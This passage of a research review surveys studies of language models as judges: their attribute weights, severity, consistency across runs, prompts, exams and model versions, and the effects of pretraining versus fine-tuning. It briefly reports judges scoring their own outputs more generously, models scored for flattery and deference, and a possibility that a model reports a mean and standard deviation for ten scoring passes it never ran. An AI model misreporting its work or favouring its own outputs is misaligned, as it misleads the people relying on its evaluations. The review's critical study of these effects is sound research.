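*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used the simpler approach. It scored each property as the share of pairs in which the choice went with the property minus the share in which the choice went against it. The judge in the example would score 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 for length. This score describes the responses the judge picks, but it isn't a property preference in the sense used here, because it doesn't hold other properties equal.

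Their study shows that a model's preferences as a judge can't be inferred from what it writes. They asked eight models to write responses deserving each score from 1 to 5, and compared the properties that rose with the score to the properties people favour. The highest correlation between the two was .289. When the same models chose between existing responses, the highest correlation with people's preferences was .822. GPT-4o almost always wrote a longer summary for a higher score, which people's preferences did not justify.

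Regression cannot separate the weights of two properties that always occur together, however much data there is. And if a judge responds to a property that nobody annotated, the regression will attribute its effect to whichever annotated properties tend to accompany it.

### Thirty-two models and 29 properties

Li and colleagues sampled 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users talk to two models at once and vote for the better answer. They fitted separate property weights for each of ten kinds of request, such as code or advice, and for unsafe requests. GPT-4-Turbo annotated every property except length, which came from a word count. Four of the researchers checked the annotations for 50 conversations and agreed with 93.1% of the ratings of basic properties and 85.1% of the reported errors.

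To get a model's choice, they showed it both responses, ended the prompt with "The better response is Response", and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word. This method works even for base models. The fitted weights predicted about 80% of the choices for most models.

GPT-4-Turbo gave much more weight to severe errors than the site's users did. With other properties equal, it had a 76% chance of choosing the response with fewer severe errors, compared with 63% for users and at most 65% for any other model. Users disliked responses that admitted a limitation, particularly when the request was unsafe.

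The weights had some predictive value under a different judging prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has its own judging instructions, Li and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write answers with either the three properties that a given judge most preferred or the three it least preferred. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, asking for the most-preferred properties raised the win rate from 50% to 82%, while asking for the least-preferred ones left it at 52%. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the win rates were 51% and 22%. Such instructions may also change properties that they don't mention.

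### Base models and their aligned versions

The 30 open models were 10 base models and 20 versions fine-tuned from them. Li and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by correlating their 29 weights and averaging over the kinds of request. They also measured how strongly each model favoured one answer by the difference between its log probabilities for "A" and "B".

| Base model | Aligned versions | Average similarity to base | Log-probability gap: base | Log-probability gap: aligned |
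|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3 | .52 | 0.49 | 3.03 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 4 | .89 | 0.47 | 1.99 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 3 | .89 | 0.68 | 4.06 |
| Qwen 7B | 1 | .89 | 0.76 | 2.93 |
| Qwen 14B | 1 | .96 | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 72B | 1 | .96 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Yi 6B | 1 | .88 | 0.60 | 2.89 |
| Yi 34B | 1 | .94 | 1.98 | 3.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | .88 | 0.92 | 5.46 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 1 | .84 | 1.01 | 7.61 |

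The similarities are high for every model except LLaMA-2 7B, and Li and colleagues conclude that alignment leaves a model's preferences largely unchanged. But they also found that models of similar size have similar preferences, whoever made them. Similarity averaged .88 between pairs of larger models, .83 between pairs of smaller models, and .74 between a larger and a smaller model.

This makes the base-model result much less informative about traits. The four larger base models in the table have an average similarity of .91 to their own aligned versions, barely more than the .88 average for large models in general. Mistral 8x7B's similarity is .84, which is below .88. If each model had its own preferences, fixed in pretraining, an aligned model should resemble its own base clearly more than it resembles other companies' models of the same size. These figures show little sign of that, and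 fit a set of preferences that most models of a given size share and that the fine-tuning of the time did not change.

Li and colleagues also compared models by series and found an average similarity of .81 both within and between series. This is weaker evidence against an effect of pretraining than it seems, because they treated Vicuna, WizardLM and Tulu-2 as separate series from LLaMA-2, although all three start from LLaMA-2 base models, and because most series mix large and small models.

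Alignment made the model favour one answer much more strongly. The base model's log-probability gap of 0.68 means odds of about two to one for the favoured answer, while the aligned model's gap of 4.06 means odds of 58 to one. Correlating the regression weights misses this change because the regression used only which answer was more probable, not by how much. Someone who repeatedly sampled verdicts on the same pair of answers would often get different verdicts from the base model, but almost always the same one from the aligned model.

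### Similar preferences or similar weaknesses

Small models may resemble each other because they are poor judges in the same way. A low weight for severe errors can mean that a model gives them little importance or fails to notice them, and the regression can't distinguish the two. A model that misses factual errors has to rely on what it can detect, such as length or formatting. Fine-tuning a small model for conversation probably does little to help it detect false claims, so its weights would stay the same whether or not it had consistent preferences. In the extreme case of LLaMA-2 7B, the regression predicted only 63% of the model's choices, and Li and colleagues suspect that it has no consistent preferences at all.

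GPT-4-Turbo was the only annotator, so if a judge rejects a response because of an error that GPT-4-Turbo overlooked, the choice looks arbitrary and the estimated weight for errors is too low. GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the judges, and its choices were the easiest to predict, at 87%. This may be partly because the same model found the errors and chose the winner.

Many of the properties also overlap, since a clear response is often also well formatted and rich in information. With only 400 conversations for most kinds of request, the separate effect of each of the 29 properties can't be estimated precisely. Li and colleagues therefore used a statistical prior that pulls weights toward zero unless the evidence for them is strong. This makes the estimates steadier, but the correlation between two models' weights can then depend heavily on the few large ones that most judges share, such as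 the weight for severe errors.

Averaging over display order also hides differences in how strongly judges favor the response shown first. Suppose a model adds 3 to the log odds of whichever response comes first, and only 0.1 for better content. The better response gets log odds of 3.1 when it comes first and −2.9 when it comes second. The average is 0.1, so the study records a choice based on content. In ordinary use, with each pair shown once, this model would nearly always pick the first response. Fine-tuning could remove this bias completely without changing the estimated preference weights.

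The open models also date from 2023, and six of the ten comparisons rely on a single aligned version. Developers had tuned these models for conversation, not to change how they judge, so the result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning aimed at a preference could do. Testing that would require training the same base model in different ways.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that the Skywork judge had no bias toward longer responses, unlike the other three judges it compared, possibly because its training differed substantially from theirs. The comparison cannot show whether those differences were in pretraining or fine-tuning.

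### The same description, a different winner

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used newer models and far more data in *JudgeProfile*. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and asked 21 judges for an overall choice on each pair. They also asked every judge which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity or factual accuracy. They used a separate prompt for each attribute and showed each pair in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. Because every judge labels the attributes itself, the researchers can separate how a judge compares two responses on an attribute from how much that attribute counts in its overall choice.

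On a question about home workouts, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which response was better. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found response A more insightful. Across the whole collection, judges that picked different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of an attribute.

That figure excludes every attribute on which either judge did not pick the same response in both display orders, which left only 22% of the possible comparisons. When Cao and colleagues used just the first reading of each attribute, judges agreed about attributes 76.5% of the time and about winners 76.7% of the time, so the difference nearly disappeared.

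Judges also agreed least about some of the attributes that best predicted their choices. When two of the 21 judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more verbose 92.5% of the time. They agreed on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time and on factual accuracy 64.2% of the time, so some apparent differences in taste are disagreements about which response is right.

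Judges still differ in how they weight attributes. Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's weights on separate halves of the data, and the two sets matched closely, with reliabilities from .911 to .986. The weights of different judges correlated at only .609 on average. If all the judges had the same true weights, estimation error would have lowered the correlation only to about .944. The differences remained when the researchers replaced each judge's own attribute readings with the majority's, which gave a correlation of .575.

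This evidence that judges have individual preferences is much better than Li and colleagues', but it comes from one set of prompts and one overall choice per pair. Both halves of the data came from the same 17 datasets, so the high reliabilities do not show that a judge would weight the properties the same way on a different kind of task.

Differences in weights don't account for most of a judge's behaviour. A judge's own attribute readings and weights predicted 82.2% of its choices. When Cao and colleagues substituted the weights of one other model, Qwen3.5-27B, the figure fell only to 79.9%. Substituting another judge's readings lowered it to 73.9%. They warn that the two substitutions differ in size, so the comparison doesn't measure how much readings and weights each contribute. The results do suggest that a judge can have distinctive weights and still choose much as another judge would.

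Judges from the same model family sometimes weight attributes similarly. When the researchers fitted all the judges on the majority's readings, Qwen3.5-27B, its 122B and 397B relatives, and Qwen3.6-27B had their three largest positive weights on the same attributes: calibration (how well the response's confidence fits the evidence), quality of strategy, and following instructions. Google's Gemma models were less alike. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma 4 31B gave the most weight to following instructions. These results don't show whether the preferences come from pretraining or fine-tuning.

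### Changing the weights without retraining the judge

If a judge describes responses well but gives their attributes the wrong weights, a user can keep the descriptions and replace the weights. Cao and colleagues call this reweighting. They took each judge's 87 attribute readings, fitted new weights to the correct or preferred answers in three quarters of each dataset, and tested the weights on the rest. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

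For four of the judges, the researchers compared reweighting with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and with a written rubric that named the six attributes with the largest weights.

| Judge | Unadapted | Rubric | Reweighting, 6 attributes | Fine-tuning, 256 labels | Reweighting, 256 labels | Fine-tuning, all labels | Reweighting, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
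| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

The figures are percentages of agreement with the reference labels, and the 256 labels are per dataset. Reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges with 256 labels, but fine-tuning won on three when all the labels were used. Reweighting is therefore the better choice when labels are scarce, but not in general. The rubric did worse than six-attribute reweighting on three judges and about equally well on the fourth.

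RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, inflates the average gain. Agreement on it rose from 65% to 94%, and without it the average gain across all 21 judges falls from 5.49 points to 3.99. RM-Bench contains responses in several styles, but Cao and colleagues used only pairs in which the right answer was plain and the wrong one was elaborate. Weights that penalise length and formatting will do very well on such pairs even if they do not make the judge better at identifying the right answer.

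A similar shortcut may explain part of the next-largest gain, from 62% to 79% on MT-Bench, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simple predictor on surface features of the answers, such as length and punctuation. The predictor matched 67.4% of the votes without any information about whether an answer was right.

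Reweighting can also make a good judge worse. On JudgeBench, which includes pairs where one answer is verifiably correct, Kimi-K3 agreed with 93.5% of the labels before reweighting and 80.5% after. The judge had probably used information about correctness that a sum of 87 attributes could not reproduce.

The weights also depend on the dataset that supplied the labels. Picking the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. Weights fitted on Nectar would therefore reward verbosity in PPE Best-of-K, where the labels usually favor the less verbose response. Judging a pair on all 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls, so the six-attribute version is far more practical.

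### Editing one thing at a time

Even a large regression only shows which properties correlate with winning. Controlled edits come closer to showing cause, because the researcher changes one thing in a text and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. Chen and colleagues did this with claims that go beyond their evidence. In the invented sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults over 60," deleting "over 60" widens the claim's scope, and replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" strengthens it. If the evidence supports only the original, a good judge should object to both edits, but not to reordering the clauses or changing the formatting.

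One language model wrote the edits, a model from another family checked them, and three people decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original. Without the human check, a blind spot shared by language models could affect which edits counted as real changes. Seven judges from other model families then graded how well each claim stayed within its evidence, and the researchers used a cut-off to turn the grades into verdicts.

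Chen and colleagues report two rates for each judge. Invariance is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict the same, and sensitivity is the share of real changes that alter it. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, so invariance means little without sensitivity. They set each judge's cut-off so that invariance was at least .90. At those cut-offs, invariance averaged .945 and sensitivity averaged only .319.

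The judges detected wider scope more often (.383) than greater strength (.262). They were worst at detecting a deleted hedge such as "may", which changed the verdict only 21% of the time. All seven judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength, so this looks like a shared weakness rather than an individual preference.

Overall sensitivity varied widely, from .093 for Llama 4 Scout to .561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of that range reflects the cut-offs, since a judge that changes its verdicts less often will usually have higher invariance and lower sensitivity, and Llama's invariance was .979 while Haiku's was .917. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an invariance of .968 and a sensitivity of .408, so this trade-off can't explain all of the range.

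These figures may understate the judges' sensitivity to edits, because an edit can lower a judge's grade slightly without changing the verdict, which changes only when the grade crosses the cut-off. The seven judges were also mostly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better.

The regressions would not reveal this weakness. In ordinary pairs, a response that overstates its evidence may also be badly organised or contain other errors. If a judge rejects it for those reasons, the regression can still assign the judge a substantial weight for accuracy. Edited pairs remove these other differences between the responses.

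Editing experiments have not settled whether judges prefer length for its own sake. Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen sentences without changing the claims in them, but their annotators could not agree on whether the longer versions claimed more. Agreement was .689 for padding and .404 for added explanation, both below the preset minimum of .75, so the researchers dropped those edits. Some early padding used phrases that add a claim, such as "as is well known". After the researchers filtered those out, one annotator still held that describing something more precisely changes what a sentence says. A regression weight for length has the same problem, because interpreting it requires knowing when two responses of different lengths are otherwise equal.

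## Measuring again with other runs, prompts, tasks and versions

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing judges under one set of instructions, on one kind of work and in one version of each model. Researchers have also repeated the measurements with new runs, reworded rubrics, different exams and successive model versions. Severity is far more stable in some of these tests than in others.

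### How much of a difference carries over

Suppose a judge's severity on an essay topic is the sum of a general part, which is the same for every topic, and a part specific to that topic. The share of the variance in severity that carries over from one context to another is then

$$\text{carry-over share} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge by context}}}$$

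The share ranges from 0, where the gaps between judges in one context don't help predict the gaps in another, to 1, where the gaps are the same in every context. It is also the expected correlation between the judges' severities in two contexts.

Sunkavalli's variance components for the eight topics in the Brazilian exam give 4,048 / (4,048 + 245), or about .94. Two random judges typically differ by about 90 points on the 1,000-point scale, and changing the topic typically changes that gap by about 31 points.

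The .94 covers only changes of topic. All eight topics used the same rubric, scale, language and scoring instructions, and the students were all practising for the same exam. The 4,048 therefore includes any harshness that judges show only with that rubric. Predicting severity on a different exam requires the judge-by-exam variance, which can't be estimated from a single exam.

Three other sets of published figures give much lower shares.

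| What changes | Judge variance | Judge-by-context variance | Carry-over share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, within the Brazilian exam | 4,048 | 245 | .94 |
| Essay set, among the four English sets | 19.8 | 18.9 | .51 |
| Story task, within AP Chinese | 0.036 | 0.070 | .34 |
| Email task, within AP Chinese | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |

The rows use different scales, so only the last column is comparable between them. The English figures come from the average severity of 11 judges on each set, as a percentage of the set's score range. Unlike the Brazilian topics, each English set has its own rubric and scale. The Chinese figures are rough because there were only two tasks of each type. They use the components that Song, Lee and Jiao published for seven models.

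The share also depends on which judges are in the panel. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest judge on three of the four English sets, and removing it lowers the English share from .51 to .31. One consistently extreme judge can make severity look much more stable than it is for the other judges.

Even with a high share, a correction might not work elsewhere, because the share does not measure shifts common to all judges. The judges' scores averaged 31% of the range below the trained raters' on English set 7, but only 8% below on set 8. An offset estimated on set 7 would be far too large for set 8, even if the gaps between judges were the same on both sets.

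### Repeated runs

Average severity is almost bound to be stable across repeated runs, because averaging many scores removes most of the random variation. In the Brazilian audit, two scores from the same judge for the same essay typically differ by about 61 points. But each judge's severity is an average over 2,931 scores, so random sampling moves it by less than one point. Even changing the temperature moved it by no more than 9 points.

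Single verdicts are less stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about 30% of the tasks, but on another 28%, more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the majority. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, so the rate would probably be lower when one response is clearly better. The order of the two responses also varied at random between trials, so some of the reversals may come from position bias. *Rating Roulette* (2025) likewise reports that judges are often inconsistent when the prompt and settings stay the same.

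*Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from repeated runs, that each judge has a stable "evaluative disposition" that shapes how it interprets any rubric. Nine judges scored 120 video-based items three times each, for 3,240 evaluations in all. The judges barely agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yet a classifier given only the rubric scores identified which judge produced them 77.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Adding information about each judge's habits raised this to 89.9%.

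Alpha, like kappa, falls when judges differ in severity, so it can be near zero even when they rank the items identically. For example, if one judge always scores a full grade lower than another, alpha is zero when each judge's scores have a standard deviation of half a grade.

A judge can also be easy to recognise without having a trait that carries over to other conditions. For example, judge A might average 4 and judge B might average 3 under one rubric, with very little variation between runs, and these averages might swap under a second rubric. A classifier trained on scores from the first rubric would identify the judges almost perfectly on new runs with that rubric but get nearly every one wrong on the second. The 77.1% would be evidence of a trait that carries over only if the classifier had been trained on some rubrics and tasks and then succeeded on others.

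A gap of a fifth of a grade is enough to identify a judge whose average barely moves from run to run, although a gap that small would rarely change a student's result.

Nasser's classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.2 with 99.6% accuracy, although both come from OpenAI. This is evidence that a judge's habits change from one version to the next. The traits that make a judge recognisable seem to belong more to the particular model than to its family.

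A judge can be consistent between runs and still have a strong bias, and its consistency may depend on the task. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two with both a test-retest reliability above .95 and a strong position bias. In *Learning to Judge* (2026), language models wrote their own scoring criteria and then applied them. Each model was consistent with itself but differed from the others, and their scoring became less reliable on factual and knowledge-intensive material.

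### Reworded instructions

Sunkavalli also varied the wording of the instructions, as Zhu recommends, using one independently written paraphrase of the rubric in each language. In Portuguese, the judges' severity ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of .89. In English, tau was only .56, below the minimum of .8 that Sunkavalli had set.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. Eleven judges make 55 pairs, so the tau of .89 in Portuguese means that 3 pairs switched, and the tau of .56 in English means that 12 did.

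The English result arose partly because the judges were so close to begin with. On set 1, nine of the 11 judges were within seven percentage points of each other, so small changes in severity could reorder them. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was steadier, falling from 33% of the score range to 26%. To learn which of two similar judges is harsher, a user would have to test them with the exact wording they plan to use, but an extreme judge like Haiku 4.5 may be easier to identify.

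One paraphrase per language is a small sample of possible instructions. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues tested 27 prompts on each of three models in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, presented at a conference on educational data mining in June 2026. The models marked 153 psychology essays from three British universities. The prompts differed in how much of the rubric they included, whether they described the usual distribution of marks, and how they told the model to arrive at its mark. For each model, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in error between prompts came from each of these three choices.

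| Part of the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rubric detail | not significant | not significant | 57% |
| Information about the distribution of marks | 24% | not significant | not significant |
| Method of reaching a mark | 32% | 35% | not significant |

If these patterns are real, changing a prompt affects some judges more than others, which also changes the gaps between them. The evidence is only suggestive. With 27 prompts per model, the 95% interval for Gemini's 57% runs from 29% to 78%, and the others are just as wide. An effect may be similar in size for two models even if it is significant for only one. The researchers also measured total error, which combines severity with every other kind of mistake, so the percentages do not measure how much severity itself changed.

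The best prompt also differed between universities. At one, Gemini produced the smallest error of all when given the full rubric, the usual distribution of marks and a warning that language models compress scores. At another, it produced the largest error of all with almost the same prompt, without the warning. Its typical error there was 13.9 marks, compared with 11.4 from giving every essay the average mark. Corsi and colleagues picked these extremes from many combinations tested on about 50 essays per university, so the gap between them overstates the difference to expect on new essays.

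Instructions affect property preferences as well as severity. *What makes the whole?* examined how judges' scores for separate attributes combine into an overall score, using four models, three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The structure of the rubric explained 38.4% of the variation in how the scores combined, and the choice of model explained 2.2%. This seriously weakens the claim that each judge has its own weights, since a different rubric might have considerably changed the weights that Cao and colleagues measured.

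Even careful edits to a rubric can shift a judge's preferences. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes rubric revisions that keep the same criteria and pass the usual validation tests. Some of these revisions shifted the judge's preferences in a consistent direction on a different kind of material, where accuracy fell by 27.9% in the worst case. Performance on the validation benchmark stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the change.

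Some differences between judges change in size but keep their direction when they are measured again. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models score their own and one another's explanations of payment risk on a 10-point scale, first with the writing model's name shown and then with it hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanations 0.77 points higher than the other four models did on average, and Grok 4 scored its own 0.71 points higher. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored theirs about 0.3 points lower. Hiding the names shrank these gaps by 25.8% on average but reversed none of them.

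Wang and colleagues call this self-evaluation bias, but some of it may be a difference in severity, because a judge that scores every text generously will also score its own above the other judges' average. The study's measure of stability is also doubtful. The prompt told each judge to run ten scoring passes itself and report their mean and standard deviation, but a model can write a plausible standard deviation without doing the ten passes.

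### A different exam

In an exploratory comparison, Sunkavalli measured how far each judge's severity moved between the Brazilian and the English essays, in standard deviations of the human marks. The changes ranged from −0.84 to +0.42. One standard deviation is about 180 points on the Brazilian scale, so the gap between the judges at the two ends of that range changed by roughly 225 points, about as much as the 219-point spread among all the judges on the Brazilian essays. Sunkavalli flagged five of the 11 judges as behaving differently in the two collections.

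The order of the judges changed too. Llama 3.3 70B was the only judge more lenient than the human marks on the Brazilian essays, but it was the fifth harshest of 11 on the English essays, where its scores averaged 19% of the score range below those of the trained raters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from harshest on the Brazilian essays to sixth harshest on the English ones. Nova Lite was second harshest on both. The judges' severities on the Brazilian essays correlate at only .31 with their average severities on the English sets. With only 11 judges, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.36 to .77. Even the top of that range is well below the .94 correlation for a change of topic within one exam.

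Much of the change may come from the form of the rubric. Sunkavalli had 11 judges mark 125 of the Brazilian essays again, with one overall mark from 0 to 1,000 instead of five separate marks. Although the essays were the same, the judges' severities moved by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, nearly the same range as between the two exams. A school that estimated a judge's offset from five separate marks therefore could not assume that it applies to a single overall mark.

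The two exams also differ in language, genre, scale, students and human raters, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Language alone could easily matter. In *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested judges and reward models on material with the same meaning in different languages, and found that high accuracy in choosing the better response does not guarantee neutral scoring across languages.

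Judges' performance rankings vary, as their severity rankings do. Some of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested moved by up to 14 places in performance from one benchmark to another.

### A new version of the same model

Severity can change when a provider releases a new model version, even if the rubric and exam stay the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models. In the table, a positive number means the newer model is more lenient, and 10 points on the Brazilian scale equal 1% of its range.

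| Older and newer model | Brazilian essays (points) | English essays (% of range) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | −0.6 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −2.0 |

To check whether the Brazilian shifts were due to chance, Sunkavalli randomly reversed the signs of the differences between versions many times and recorded the largest average shift each time. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of the recorded ones. This shows that the shifts are real, but not that they are all large enough to matter. With 977 essays, the test can detect even a 19-point change in Opus, which few students would notice. By contrast, a 133-point change is about two thirds of a rubric step on each of the five criteria.

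Severity changed between versions of Sonnet, but not in the same way on every exam. On the Brazilian essays, version 4.5 was more lenient than version 4, and version 4.6 was much harsher than either. On the English essays, version 4.6 was slightly more lenient than 4.5 on average, and nearly 8% of the range more lenient on sets 7 and 8. The English figures depend more on the wording of the rubric, so the contrast needs to be replicated. If it holds, updating a model does not shift its severity by a fixed amount, and a user who measured the change on one exam could correct in the wrong direction on another.

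Quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the human marks, clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement. In the fifth, the Llama pair, severity shifted by 71 points with no clear change in kappa. Checking only agreement can therefore miss a substantial shift in severity, though it would have revealed most of those in this audit.

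These comparisons involve hosted services, so a shift could come from the model's parameters or from the software and hardware that run it. Providers may compress a model's parameters or process requests in batches, and either could affect scores. Repeating the test with downloaded models on fixed equipment would rule out these provider effects.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, seem to find more stability. They compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model, from M2 to M2.7, on four datasets. Accuracy on the three datasets of paired responses never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine tests showed a significant difference. Model size had a larger effect in Qwen3, the other family they tested. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons, the 1.7-billion-parameter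 version was 46% accurate and the 4-billion version was 62% accurate.

Their result is compatible with the severity shifts in the audit, because comparisons cannot reveal severity. Two releases can also have similar accuracy without making the same choices. If an update corrects 40 wrong verdicts and makes 40 correct ones wrong, 80 verdicts have changed but accuracy stays the same, so the test finds no difference.

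Biases in the choices did vary with the model. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts on LLMBar and the MiniMax releases changed 12% to 15%. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, so some of a judge's apparent individual position bias may reflect how well it can tell the responses apart.

### Human severity over time

These studies cannot show whether language models are less stable raters than people. The gap of about 1% between the trained raters of the English essays comes from a single round of marking, and neither essay collection in the audit includes later marks from the same people. *Rating Roulette* notes that existing benchmarks contain no data on whether human annotators agree with themselves. People's marking can drift too. A direct comparison would require the same examiners to mark the same essays again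 months later, ideally after forgetting their first marks.

A model update is also more like replacing an examiner than like one examiner changing over time. Replacing a human examiner can make a large difference too. Two of Eckes's raters differed by 26% of the score range, about twice the largest version shift in the Brazilian audit. But a school knows when it hires a new examiner, while a user may not notice when a provider replaces the model behind a name.

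### Whether developers leave a signature

Even if severity changes from version to version, all of a developer's models might share a broader tendency. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, looked for such tendencies in 18 models from six developers. The models filled in blanks in short passages by choosing among five options that spanned a scale. On 14 of the 18 scales, one end represents a flaw, such as flattery or overconfidence.

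The developers' average scores fell in a similar order on those 14 scales. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was .527. Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest level of the flaw on 13 scales, and Meta had the highest on ten. Without Meta, the other four developers with complete data still give a W of about .42, so the pattern does not depend on Meta alone. The evidence is weaker than 14 separate confirmations would be, because five of the scales measure some form of flattery or deference and two measure the same flaw with the direction reversed.

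An early abstract of the paper, from February, covered nine models and described tendencies that "outlive individual model versions". The later version covers twice as many models and is more cautious. Bosnjakovic reports there that models from the same developer differ from each other about as much as the developers' averages do. Meta had the worst average on false balance, the treatment of a well-supported view and a weak one as equals. Yet its Llama 3.3 70B did better than every Anthropic model, and a much smaller Llama model caused the poor average. Newer generations showed less false balance than their predecessors in 26 of 30 comparisons. The order of developers may therefore be fairly stable even though the behaviour changes between generations.

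None of this measured grading, and each model took the test only once. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In it, eighteen models graded 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course as incorrect (0), almost correct (0.5) or correct (1).

| Developer | Models | Lowest average grade | Highest average grade | Mean of the averages |
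|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | .418 | .608 | .501 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | .346 | .454 | .400 |
| Google | 5 | .368 | .506 | .437 |
| OpenAI | 8 | .290 | .515 | .427 |

Models from the same developer often ranked the answers alike. Within the GPT-5 family, for example, rank correlations were .80 to .89, while the lowest among all 18 models were about .55. Models from the same developer were much less alike in severity. Mean severity differed by only .10 between developers, but by at least that much among each developer's own models, and by more than twice that among OpenAI's. A judge's developer may therefore help predict which answers the judge will prefer, but is a poor guide to how harshly it will grade.

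Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most lenient of the 18 models, but Haiku 4.5, a later model in the same line, was the harshest judge of the English essays in Sunkavalli's audit. The tasks differ too much to attribute this difference to the new version alone, but a user who expected Haiku 4.5 to be lenient because 3.5 Haiku was would have been wrong about those essays.

Even if a developer signature were consistent, its cause would be unclear, because models from one developer may share fine-tuning data and system settings as well as pretraining text.

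## Training experiments on what pretraining fixes and fine-tuning changes

Every finished judge combines one base model with one course of fine-tuning, so comparing finished judges cannot show which of the two caused a difference. In this invented example, a developer fine-tunes each of two base models separately on two sets of marked essays, producing four judges. The table shows the average mark each judge gives the same test essays.

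| | Fine-tuned on set 1 | Fine-tuned on set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model P | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Base model Q | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Suppose one company sells P fine-tuned on set 1 and another sells Q fine-tuned on set 2. A buyer who sees averages of 3.0 and 4.4 cannot tell how much of the 1.4 gap comes from the base models and how much from the fine-tuning essays. Comparing all four judges, with each model fine-tuned on each set, shows that Q is 0.4 more lenient than P on either set and that set 2 makes either model a full grade more lenient than set 1 does.

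The gap of 0.4 in this example is inherited, because it follows the base model whichever essays the developer uses. But switching to the other essays changes severity by a whole grade. Evidence that a habit comes from the base model therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning has little effect on it.

Comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version seems to avoid the problem. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues did this for models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families in *Instructed to Bias* (2023). The biases they measured included the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average. On a scale from −1 to 1, Mistral's score for this effect rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after fine-tuning on instructions. They concluded that such tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones.

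However, a base model that barely understands the question will choose almost at random, so its bias score will be close to zero. A rise after fine-tuning could mean that the model became more biased or that it began to understand the task. The comparison also cannot show whether different fine-tuning data would have had the same effect. This second weakness also applies to Li and colleagues' finding that aligned models keep their base models' preferences.

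### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Three of the four *Instructed to Bias* researchers later developed cross-tuning to address the second weakness. Itzhak and colleagues used two models with public training data. OLMo-7B's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations, and T5-11B's developers had fine-tuned it on Flan, which combines over 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model separately on each dataset, three times with different random seeds, which gave 12 models.

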